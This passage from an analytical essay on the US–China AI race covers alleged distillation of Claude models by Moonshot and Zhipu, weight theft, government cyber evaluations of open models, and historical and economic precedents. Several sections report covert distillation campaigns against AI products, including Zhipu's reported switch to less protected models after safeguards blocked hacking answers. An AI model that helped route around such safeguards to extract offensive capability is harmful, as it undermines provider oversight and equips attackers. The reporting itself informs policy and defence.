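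The US government took up the accusation on 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that "Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He also called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation and objected only to large-scale, covert campaigns, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In the September advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and wrote that the Chinese government probably knew of it.

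Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). One of its employees, Randy Xian, had replied to Kratsios in July. He said Fable was publicly released on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). The Chinese Ministry of Commerce made the same point about timing, called the accusation baseless, and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

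Moonshot could have used distillation from Fable 5 in training K3, despite the short time available. Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. That is too little time to train so large a model from scratch, but distillation usually comes after the main training run and needs far less data. DeepSeek, for example, used only about 800,000 examples to turn small ordinary models into reasoning models.

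Moonshot's campaign was much larger. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to the company. If each answer had 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the total would be 23 billion. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 670 times as many. Distillation on this scale could therefore have shaped how K3 reasons and uses tools, but could hardly have supplied most of its knowledge.

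The American evidence also has gaps. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but its general charge is credible because it gives dates, volumes and numbers of accounts. But its account of Moonshot's campaign is about Opus, a less capable line of models than Fable. The only attempt on Fable it describes came from another Chinese company, Zhipu (also called Z.AI).

The NSA, CISA and FBI list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for V3 and R1, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 eight months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but they say this distillation took place by mid-2025, and Sonnet 4.5 came out that September. Moonshot very probably distilled Claude on a large scale, but the specific claim about Fable and K3 rests on information the government has not published, and nobody has shown how much weaker K3 would be without Claude's answers.

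Labs can make distillation harder. Claude now summarises its reasoning before answering, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training, and Anthropic requires some suspicious accounts to verify their identity. The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of such defences, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New US limits on overseas computing could delay the model further.

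Withholding a model is a stronger defence against distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. But a lab that keeps its best model off the market gives up the income from selling it. Because a follower can distil only the models it can access, its progress through distillation depends on when the leader releases them, and a follower with no other source of progress could never pass the leader. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, drew that conclusion about China in September, ABC News reported. The conclusion holds only if Chinese labs have no ideas of their own, and R1's published method is good evidence that they do.

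### Staff and spies

Papers leave out much of what makes a training run succeed, such as which experiments failed and which early signs of trouble to act on. People take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. In early 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, to lead basic research in Seed, its AI unit. A year later a Seed model was the highest-rated Chinese model on Arena. ByteDance also had plenty of money and engineers, so it is impossible to say how much of that was due to Wu.

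Governments can refuse visas or stop people from leaving, and companies can use non-compete agreements where the law allows them. California, where most American frontier labs are, does not allow these agreements. Restrictions can also drive experts to take their knowledge abroad. In 1950, American officials revoked the security clearance of the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen because they suspected him of communist sympathies. Qian left for China in 1955 and later led its missile program.

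A follower can use espionage to get a lab's methods or its model weights. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Those files would have helped a rival build computing infrastructure, but stolen weights would give it a working frontier model at once.

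Better security can make theft harder. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identified 38 ways of stealing weights and concluded that keeping out the most capable states would take much more investment over several years. Secrecy has drawbacks for the leader too. Hatz cites an argument by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe that it can badly damage an organisation's deliberations and the trust states need to cooperate.

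### Hacking: from first appearance to imitation

Hacking is a good ability to trace from leader to follower because government institutes have run the same tests on both. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the model too good at hacking for general release and wanted selected organisations to fix their software first. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

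In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how quickly open models catch up with the frontier. It gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and also ran longer exercises, including a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, but got only as far in the simulated attack as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. It was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

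AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open models, because it did not tune its setup for them. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI notes that its result does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

In July AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 on exploit development, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws into working attacks, and on the same simulated network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports both tests. The average exploit score of the leading American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

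| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Most severe type of exploit, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Simulated network, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

On the network, K3 closed about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the leaders, but in exploit development it closed only 15 percent. In web design, it had beaten every American model in users' votes. A follower can therefore match the leader in one ability and be far behind in another.

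These results do not show that the lag in hacking has grown. K3 appeared only three months after the April models, and a follower four to seven months behind would not have matched them until some time between August and November. Another test suggests that imitation is fast. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every model publicly tested on CyScenarioBench scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some of its tasks in early 2026, and K3 has now done so too.

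Even an unreliable attacker can be dangerous if it can keep trying. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If attempts are independent, a 10 percent chance of success per attempt gives a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 96 percent in 30. Real networks would be harder to attack, because the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

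K3's weakness may be partly because Moonshot could not distil abilities that Anthropic withholds from its customers. The Decoder suggests that K3 learned from Claude's answers on programming and general knowledge, while Anthropic's safeguards blocked answers about advanced hacking. The joint test measured the American models with those safeguards switched off, so it revealed abilities that customers could hardly use.

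Anthropic's own research only partly fits this explanation. Anthropic found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities even when the copied answers contain little about them, because general reasoning carries over. Yet Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills directly, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and then turned to models it considered less well protected. It probably would not have targeted those skills if general reasoning were enough. Other explanations don't involve distillation. Clark, for example, suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to well-known benchmarks at the expense of other abilities.

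If The Decoder is right, a leader can hold back particular military skills while selling the rest of a model, and the lag in those skills will be longer than the general estimates. The delay also gives defenders what AISI describes as preparation time, when those with access to the best closed models can repair their systems before the same abilities are freely available.

### How long earlier monopolies lasted

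States have tried to keep decisive technologies to themselves before. The table shows the time from the first working mill, ship in service or test to the first comparable one in a rival state.

| Technology | First possession | First rival match | Years between | Main channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery (water-powered cotton spinning) | Britain, 1771 | Ratingen, near Düsseldorf, 1784 | 13 | Espionage and recruited workers |
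| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 | Published ideas and independent design |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 | Espionage and independent research |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 | Mostly independent research |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 | Independent development, helped by espionage |

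Several of these dates depend on what counts as a match. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some thermonuclear fuel in August 1953, only nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb, but did not test a two-stage design like the American one until 1955. Germany's first dreadnoughts had the new arrangement of big guns but not the turbine engines that made the British ship fast. The five famous cases are also a small sample, and they leave out technologies that nobody wanted to copy.

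To protect its textile machines, Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English mill, left in 1789 anyway and had cotton-spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. The dreadnought was even harder to keep exclusive, because the Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had published the idea of an all-big-gun battleship in 1903 and the US Navy was already designing one.

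Publication had a very different effect with stealth. In 1962, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a theory of how edges scatter radio waves. Engineers at the American company Lockheed used it to design the first stealth aircraft, while Russia did not bring one into service until 2020. Turning the theory into an aircraft also took computing, materials and manufacturing skill.

A country that has just matched a rival's technology is also still far from equal to that rival. In 1949 the Soviet Union had tested one bomb, while the United States had a stockpile of about 170. Britain still had more dreadnoughts than Germany when war began in 1914. Likewise, matching one of a rival's AI models still leaves a country far from equal in AI.

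### What the United States gained from its nuclear monopoly

The atomic bomb helped bring about Japan's surrender in August 1945, though the Soviet Union declared war on Japan the same week and historians still argue over which mattered more. The benefits of the American nuclear monopoly after the war are harder to identify. It let the United States send most of its soldiers home while promising to protect Western Europe, and it may have deterred a Soviet attack there, but there is little evidence that Stalin was planning one.

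The American monopoly on atomic bombs did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe, backing a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or blockading West Berlin that June. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade after 11 months because an airlift had kept the city supplied.

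The United States also failed to turn its nuclear monopoly into a lasting agreement. Its Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body control of the raw materials and the exclusive right to do dangerous nuclear work. Hatz cites Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect rivals to see any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead as the same kind of attempt.

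One reason for these modest results is that the United States had very few bombs. It had 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to the historian David Alan Rosenberg's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982). None were ready for use, because assembling one took a team of 39 people more than two days. Only about 30 aircraft could carry them. The stockpile became large just as the monopoly ended. American leaders also lacked the will to use the monopoly. A few officers and public figures called for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but Truman never adopted the idea.

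The American nuclear monopoly therefore supports skeptics less than it seems to. It shows that being the only state with a new weapon does not automatically bring control over rivals, but not what a state with hundreds of bombs and fewer scruples would have gained. AI could also be quicker to use in quantity, because the owner of a finished model can run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas the United States had to build each bomb from scarce plutonium or uranium.

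### Which kind of technology AI resembles

The long American lead in stealth fits the argument of Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become harder to copy even though spying and trade have become easier. A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of parts that affect one another, so small faults in one part can ruin the whole aircraft. The knowledge needed to prevent this comes from experience and is spread across large organisations, so a thief cannot get it by stealing the drawings.

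They compare Imperial Germany's effort to match the dreadnought with China's effort to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. Germany succeeded quickly because its shipyards and steelmakers already had most of the necessary skills. China had much more help from espionage but could not make good enough engines, and its first J-20 fighters flew with Russian ones. China has since built several hundred J-20s and fitted many of them with its own engines, so complexity delayed imitation by decades but did not prevent it.

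Frontier models are easier to copy than fighters, and this is the difference that matters most to the theory. A copied set of weights works exactly as well as the original, whereas a rival with copied drawings still has to build the aircraft. Apart from the chips, training a model also requires less specialised industry than making a jet engine. The central ideas in training can be short enough to write down, as R1's reward formula was. A follower can test a new idea on a small model in hours or days before paying to train a large one, while an engine maker needs years to develop and test a new design. Copying has been fast in practice too, with DeepSeek reproducing reasoning models in 130 days.

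Chips fit the theory much better. Making the most advanced ones takes thousands of steps and requires machines that very few companies can build, and much of the skill lies with experienced staff and suppliers. A state that stole every design file would still lack the factories. Weapon systems that use AI may also be hard to copy, as fighters are, because the model is only one of their parts.

AI also weakens the barrier that Gilli and Gilli describe, because a follower can use the leader's product to replace some of the experience it lacks. Jet engine makers don't sell their rivals a product that can help them design the next engine. Anthropic found that Alibaba used Claude to help build the training environments and infrastructure for its models, and that Zhipu used Claude to write training tasks, test solutions and filter data.

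Rivals get this help only while the leader keeps selling it. If a lab kept its best models for its own research, more and more of its know-how would be in systems that rivals could neither hire away nor query. Followers could still rediscover ideas, but with weaker AI assistants and fewer chips. Frontier models would then become harder to copy, as fighters did. The fact that followers stayed close up to 2026 is weak evidence of what would happen in that situation, because the leading labs sold nearly all of their best models to the public within months of finishing them.

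## Whether an economy can put the capability to use

A frontier model adds to a state's wealth only when people and firms use it, and usually only after they have changed how they work. Citing the three industrial revolutions, Jeffrey Ding doubts that a lead in AI converts easily into power. He argues that in each one, the state that adopted new technology most widely gained more than the states that invented it.

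### Leading industries or wide adoption

According to the older theory, great powers rise through leading sectors, new industries that grow much faster than the rest of the economy. A state that dominates such an industry early earns monopoly profits and pulls ahead of its rivals. Governments that accept this theory try to invent first, train the best experts and keep their most advanced technology from leaking abroad.

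Ding looks instead at general-purpose technologies, which each industry has to learn to use in its own way. Electricity, for example, raised productivity only after inventors had developed better power stations, new factory layouts and household appliances. When one state goes through this process faster than its rivals, its whole economy grows faster for decades, and the total gain is larger than the profits of any single industry.

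Ding argues that some states adopt a new technology faster mainly because of their "skill infrastructure", the education and training that teach large numbers of ordinary engineers to work with the technology. These engineers matter because thousands of firms need someone who can make it work, while a few star scientists are enough to invent it.

The theory fits Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, when mechanisation spread through many industries, not only cotton. Mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures to working people, and trade associations connected engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs. In the second revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany had the leading chemical industry and the most celebrated scientists. But the United States grew faster, because its firms used machine tools and interchangeable parts in almost every branch of manufacturing. In the third,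 Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. Computers then spread more widely through the American economy than through Japan's, especially in services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s.

Japan is the most useful case, because the two theories predict different outcomes. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an *Asia Policy* roundtable on Ding's book, David Kang offers the simpler explanation that Japan had too few people to match the United States. Ding replies that Japan came close, with output per head peaking at about 85 percent of the American level and total output at 71 percent. But Japan had half as many people, so 85 percent per head would give a total of about 43 percent. The 71 percent figure must therefore have been calculated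 at market exchange rates, when the yen was very strong. Kang's objection is a good one and makes Japan a weaker test than Ding suggests.

The same problem affects the comparison with China. Ding puts China's output at about 65 percent of America's and concludes that China has further to go to catch up than Japan had at its peak. That is true at market exchange rates, but after adjusting for price differences, China's economy has been larger than America's for about a decade. China is still far behind in efficiency, which Ding counts as part of power because a populous state must spend much of its income on its own people.

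Daniel Drezner has a different worry, that the theory works only in hindsight. He argues that nobody could be sure in advance which technologies would prove general-purpose, and that the gains arrive so late that few politicians would plan for them. Ding answers that researchers can identify likely candidates early, for instance by counting how many classes of patents use a technology's vocabulary. AI is a strong candidate by any such test, so the objection matters less for AI than for the theory as a whole.

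Drezner also says the book pays too little attention to politics, since some people lose from adoption and may resist it. Ding concedes that this needs more research. He suggests that one difficulty is that the benefits of wide adoption are spread over so many people that few lobby for it.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen object that Ding never specifies which training systems work, and so risks inferring good institutions from good results. They also ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own adoption. If a model can integrate itself into a firm, a country needs fewer trained engineers to adopt it, and having a large supply of them, which Ding considers decisive, becomes less of an advantage. The historical cases can't settle this, because steam engines, machine tools and the computers of the 1990s could not work out how a firm should adopt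 them.

### Why adoption could take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on Ding's work but focus more on what happens inside firms. Their *AI as Normal Technology* separates invention (new methods, such as large language models) from innovation (products that use them) and adoption (the decision to use those products). Slides Narayanan presented at the World Bank divide adoption into an early phase and a later adaptation phase, and list a measure for each stage and the factors that slow it.

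| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps its users | Products that are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, concerns about safety |
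| Adaptation | Highly personalised products | Economic statistics | Organisational change, laws and norms |

The measured lags between American and Chinese models all concern the first stage, and even a large lead there is weak evidence of a lead in the later ones. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

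Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to take decades, partly because mistakes have serious consequences in many of the most valuable uses. A widely sold AI tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could learn from driving on real roads. Organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge, so each has to find out for itself how AI fits its work.

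Their precedent is the electrification of factories, as the economic historian Paul David described it. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but for nearly 40 years electricity had little visible effect on productivity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which saved little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, but to do so they had to redesign buildings, retrain workers and give them more autonomy.

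A delay of that length would be much longer than any lag yet measured between American and Chinese models. Rivals would match the leader's models long before the leader had rebuilt its economy around them.

### What the critics answer

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to transform the world within years, replied in July 2025. Their essay *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, so hospitals and courts are poor guides to how fast AI will spread. Doctors started using AI without waiting for their hospitals to buy an approved system, and in one study 76 percent reported using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The essay also argues that AI is easy to adopt because people can consult it much as they would a junior colleague.

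*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published that September, gives a much lower figure for doctors. In a survey by the American Medical Association, about 12 percent used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that people confuse access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day.

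The two sides are partly talking about different things. National output covers the whole economy, so a few firms that adopt AI eagerly add little to it until they grow or force competitors to follow. But Alexander and colleagues care mostly about AI labs, governments and armed forces, and one fast adopter among those could matter a great deal even if the average firm changed nothing.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that adoption may be slow but rejects what Narayanan and Kapoor infer from it. It argues that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology, and that a slow transformation can still be greater than any before it. It also considers smartphones and social media, which spread within years, better comparisons than electricity. That seems right for individual use, but adopting smartphones did not require redesigning factories, as making full use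 of electricity did.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since made their claim more conditional. The 2025 guide acknowledges in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework holds "unless and until" self-improvement or something like it breaks the pattern. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still held that human and organisational change would set the pace, but announced a research group whose work will include measuring progress towards self-improvement.

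### How much people use AI

By some counts AI is the most quickly adopted technology on record. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), about one person in seven worldwide. ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply after its first two months, as critics of the "rapid adoption" story pointed out, but it later picked up again. But the figure is poor evidence of an American advantage. The United States has about 340 million people, so at least 850 million of these users live elsewhere, and many of them work for firms that compete with American ones.

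Use at work has also grown quickly. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites a survey in which 40 percent of American employees used AI at work, up from 20 percent in 2023, and estimates that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption that AI reached in two. Anthropic sells AI and benefits if adoption looks fast, but a study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss also found rapid adoption. In that study, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas only 20 percent had used personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the comparison because computers were expensive and many people counted as AI users hardly use it.

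Firms have been slower than individuals to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent. The jump reflects the broader question, so figures from before and after November 2025 are not directly comparable.

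On the new question alone, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the same survey that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49. Since most American firms are small, the overall share understates the share of workers whose firms use AI.

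So far, the measured effects are small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, far more than in the Census, probably because the questions and the mix of firms differed. But the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent.

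Simple arithmetic explains why wide use can have so little effect. If AI only helps people with their existing work,

productivity gain ≈ share of work hours spent using AI × gain per hour of use.

The study of American adults estimated that they used AI for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, and that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Both ends of that range imply a gain of 25 percent per hour of use. At that rate, if a whole workforce used AI as much as the executives did, 1.5 hours in a 40-hour week, productivity would rise by about 0.9 percent. Even if people used such tools in every working hour, output would rise by 25 percent, far short of the tripling that would let the United States match the rest of the world.

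This arithmetic does not apply when AI does whole jobs without a person, because human working hours no longer limit output. The best models of late 2026 can often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, but most of the surveys cover firms' use of earlier, weaker models. Low past productivity figures are therefore weak evidence about the agents that firms are only now starting to use.

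Economists also expect a delay between investment and results, which they call the productivity J-curve. Firms first spend time and money on retraining and reorganising, so measured productivity stays flat or falls before it rises. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the lack of economy-wide effects fits both slow adoption and the early part of such a curve. But the data count against the prediction that the models of 2023 to 2025 would transform an economy within two or three years.

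### The United States and China

Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to adopt AI. Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, cites several signs that Chinese firms were slow to take up earlier digital technology:

- In 2018, American firms' rate of cloud adoption was over 85 percent, more than double the Chinese rate. Cloud services matter because most firms get their AI through them.
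- In 2020, fewer than one in ten small and medium-sized Chinese firms had begun projects that used data and prediction to improve their operations.
- China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and many of its universities lacked the computing power to give students practical experience.

Censorship adds a further obstacle, because a chatbot can produce forbidden text on any subject and its developer is responsible for it.

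Most of this evidence is now old, and some of it no longer describes China. Ding, relying on sources from around 2019, also listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. By 2024, China was installing more than half of the world's new industrial robots and over eight times as many as the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics, though China also has many more factory workers. The number of people using generative AI in China roughly doubled in six months to 515 million in June 2025, more than a third of the population, according to the country's official internet statistics agency.

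The Chinese government has made adoption an explicit goal. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for bringing AI into science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan calls for AI devices and agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. Many local governments help small firms pay for computing. This approach is close to what Ding's theory recommends and differs from the American focus on keeping advanced technology from rivals.

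A penetration target is easy to meet on paper, however. A phone with an AI assistant may count even if its owner never opens it, and officials who must meet the target have a reason to count generously. Victor Seow, a historian in the *Asia Policy* roundtable, raises this problem with Ding's theory in general, arguing that states decide for themselves what counts as successful adoption and that systems that look impressive from a distance are often patchy in practice.

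Public opinion may help China more than official targets do. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Online surveys in China reach mainly educated city dwellers, but that can't explain all of the 44-point gap.

We can't say whether the United States or China is ahead overall, because no one has surveyed firms in both countries using the same detailed questions. Each probably has an advantage in a different part of the economy. Services make up about 80 percent of American output but less than 60 percent of Chinese output, so language models that help with office work can improve a larger share of the American economy. China should gain more from AI in robots and factories. If both guesses are right, which country adopts AI faster will depend on which kind of AI improves most.

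### A six-month lead with slower adoption

An example shows how a leader in models could fall behind in their use. Suppose that state A gets a new AI capability six months before state B. Half of A's economy uses it eight years after A gets it, but B needs only five years to reach the same point. A's head start in use is its lead in models plus B's adoption time minus its own:

0.5 + 5 − 8 = −2.5 years.

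B therefore has the capability in wide use two and a half years before A, although A invented it.

The size of B's advantage depends on how adoption proceeds. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the reluctant remain. A standard formula for the share of the economy that uses the capability after t years is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − m) / 1.5)),

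where m is the year in which the share reaches half, counted from A's invention: 8 for A and 5.5 for B. The number 1.5 sets how steep the curve is. Suppose also that full adoption raises output by 20 percent.

| Years since A's invention | A's economy using it | B's economy using it | A's output gain | B's output gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 9% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 12% | 42% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
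| 7 | 34% | 73% | 6.8% | 14.6% |
| 10 | 79% | 95% | 15.8% | 19.1% |
| 15 | 99% | 100% | 19.8% | 20.0% |

A's invention does almost nothing for its economy during the six months when only A has it. B's advantage is larger but also temporary. If B's economy started at 65 percent of the size of A's, it would reach about 70 percent in year seven and then fall back towards 65. Adopting a single capability faster therefore does not change which state is stronger.

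A steady stream of new capabilities could give B a lasting advantage, because B would always be two and a half years ahead in using them. If each year's new capabilities raised the output of an economy that used them by 2 percent, B's advantage would be about 5 percent. At 10 percent a year, it would be about 27 percent. Faster progress in AI therefore puts a slow adopter further behind in output.

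The result reverses for any capability that a small organisation can use directly. Suppose that a hacking unit in either state needs only two months to put a new model to work. The adoption times cancel out, so A leads by the full six months in cyberattacks while remaining years behind in factories. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the underlying point, writing in a May 2026 essay in their newsletter that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". AI labs that use their own models for research also avoid most of that process. Armed forces probably fall somewhere between a hacking unit and a factory.

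Slow adoption therefore keeps the leader from outgrowing its rivals economically, but not from attacking them or getting ahead of them in research. A skeptic who relies on slow adoption has to show that the leader could not gain a decisive advantage by using AI in small organisations alone.

The example also assumes that AI does nothing to speed up its own adoption. Many people who expect rapid change dispute this, because they expect future systems to learn on the job and work out how to fit into a firm. If AI shortened both states' adoption times in the same proportion, the three-year difference between them would shrink, and so would B's advantage. The advantage would disappear when both times had fallen to a sixth of their original length, or 16 months for A and ten months for B. Any further drop would put A ahead. American firms are far from that speed so far. Almost four years after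 the release of ChatGPT, three-quarters of them told the Census Bureau that they had not used AI in the previous two weeks.

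## Whether armed forces can turn the capability into an advantage

A hacking unit can use a new model within weeks, but an army has to fit it into weapons, training and chains of command. Armed forces with the same technology have often got very different results. In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and direct large armies quickly. The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain such differences.

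### What an innovation costs and whom it disrupts

Horowitz argues that money and organisation determine how fast a military innovation spreads, and applies the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The financial obstacle depends on how much each unit of hardware costs and whether civilian firms also make the technology. The organisational obstacle depends on whether a force has to rethink its main task and whether the change threatens the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. The two obstacles can combine in four ways:

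- If an innovation is cheap and fits existing habits, rivals copy it quickly and the first mover gains little.
- If it is expensive but fits existing habits, rich states adopt it and pull further ahead of poor ones.
- If it is cheap but disruptive, a newer or more flexible force can overtake the leader.
- If it is both expensive and disruptive, few states adopt it, and those that do keep a long lead over the rest.

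Aircraft carriers were expensive and disruptive. Britain built the first true carrier in 1918, but the Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships and saw carriers mainly as a way to find targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield that could attack on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed. By 2018, China had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

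The first navies to adopt aircraft carriers gained a lasting lead over states that could not operate them, but not over each other. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers in December 1941 and lost four of them six months later at Midway, to an American fleet that also attacked with carriers. A difficult innovation therefore gives a leader a lasting advantage only over rivals that fail to adopt it.

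AI is harder to classify. Training a model takes expensive chips, but the result is software that others can copy. Horowitz expected military AI to spread quickly if it grew out of commercial AI. Rival forces would then reach similar quality and compete on numbers. He expected a longer first-mover advantage if the important uses had no civilian equivalent, such as software that coordinates a whole battle or systems that can withstand jamming and deception. In practice, the United States has combined a commercial model with military software that took years to build, so a rival can match the model long before it matches the whole system.

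The organisational obstacle depends on how AI is used. Software that analyses drone footage is easy to accept because it threatens nobody's career. Swarms of cheap drones could make expensive crewed aircraft seem obsolete, so the officers who fly those aircraft have reason to resist. The US Navy tested the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself, but then paid for an unarmed refuelling drone to support crewed jets. Horowitz thinks the leading military power usually runs the greatest risk of adapting too slowly, because it sees the least need to change.

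### Cheaper prediction, scarcer judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. AI makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and of judgment about what matters.

Suppose that a model gives a probability p that a building is a missile store. An officer values a correct strike at B and puts the cost of hitting civilians by mistake at C. The strike is worthwhile if

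p > C / (B + C).

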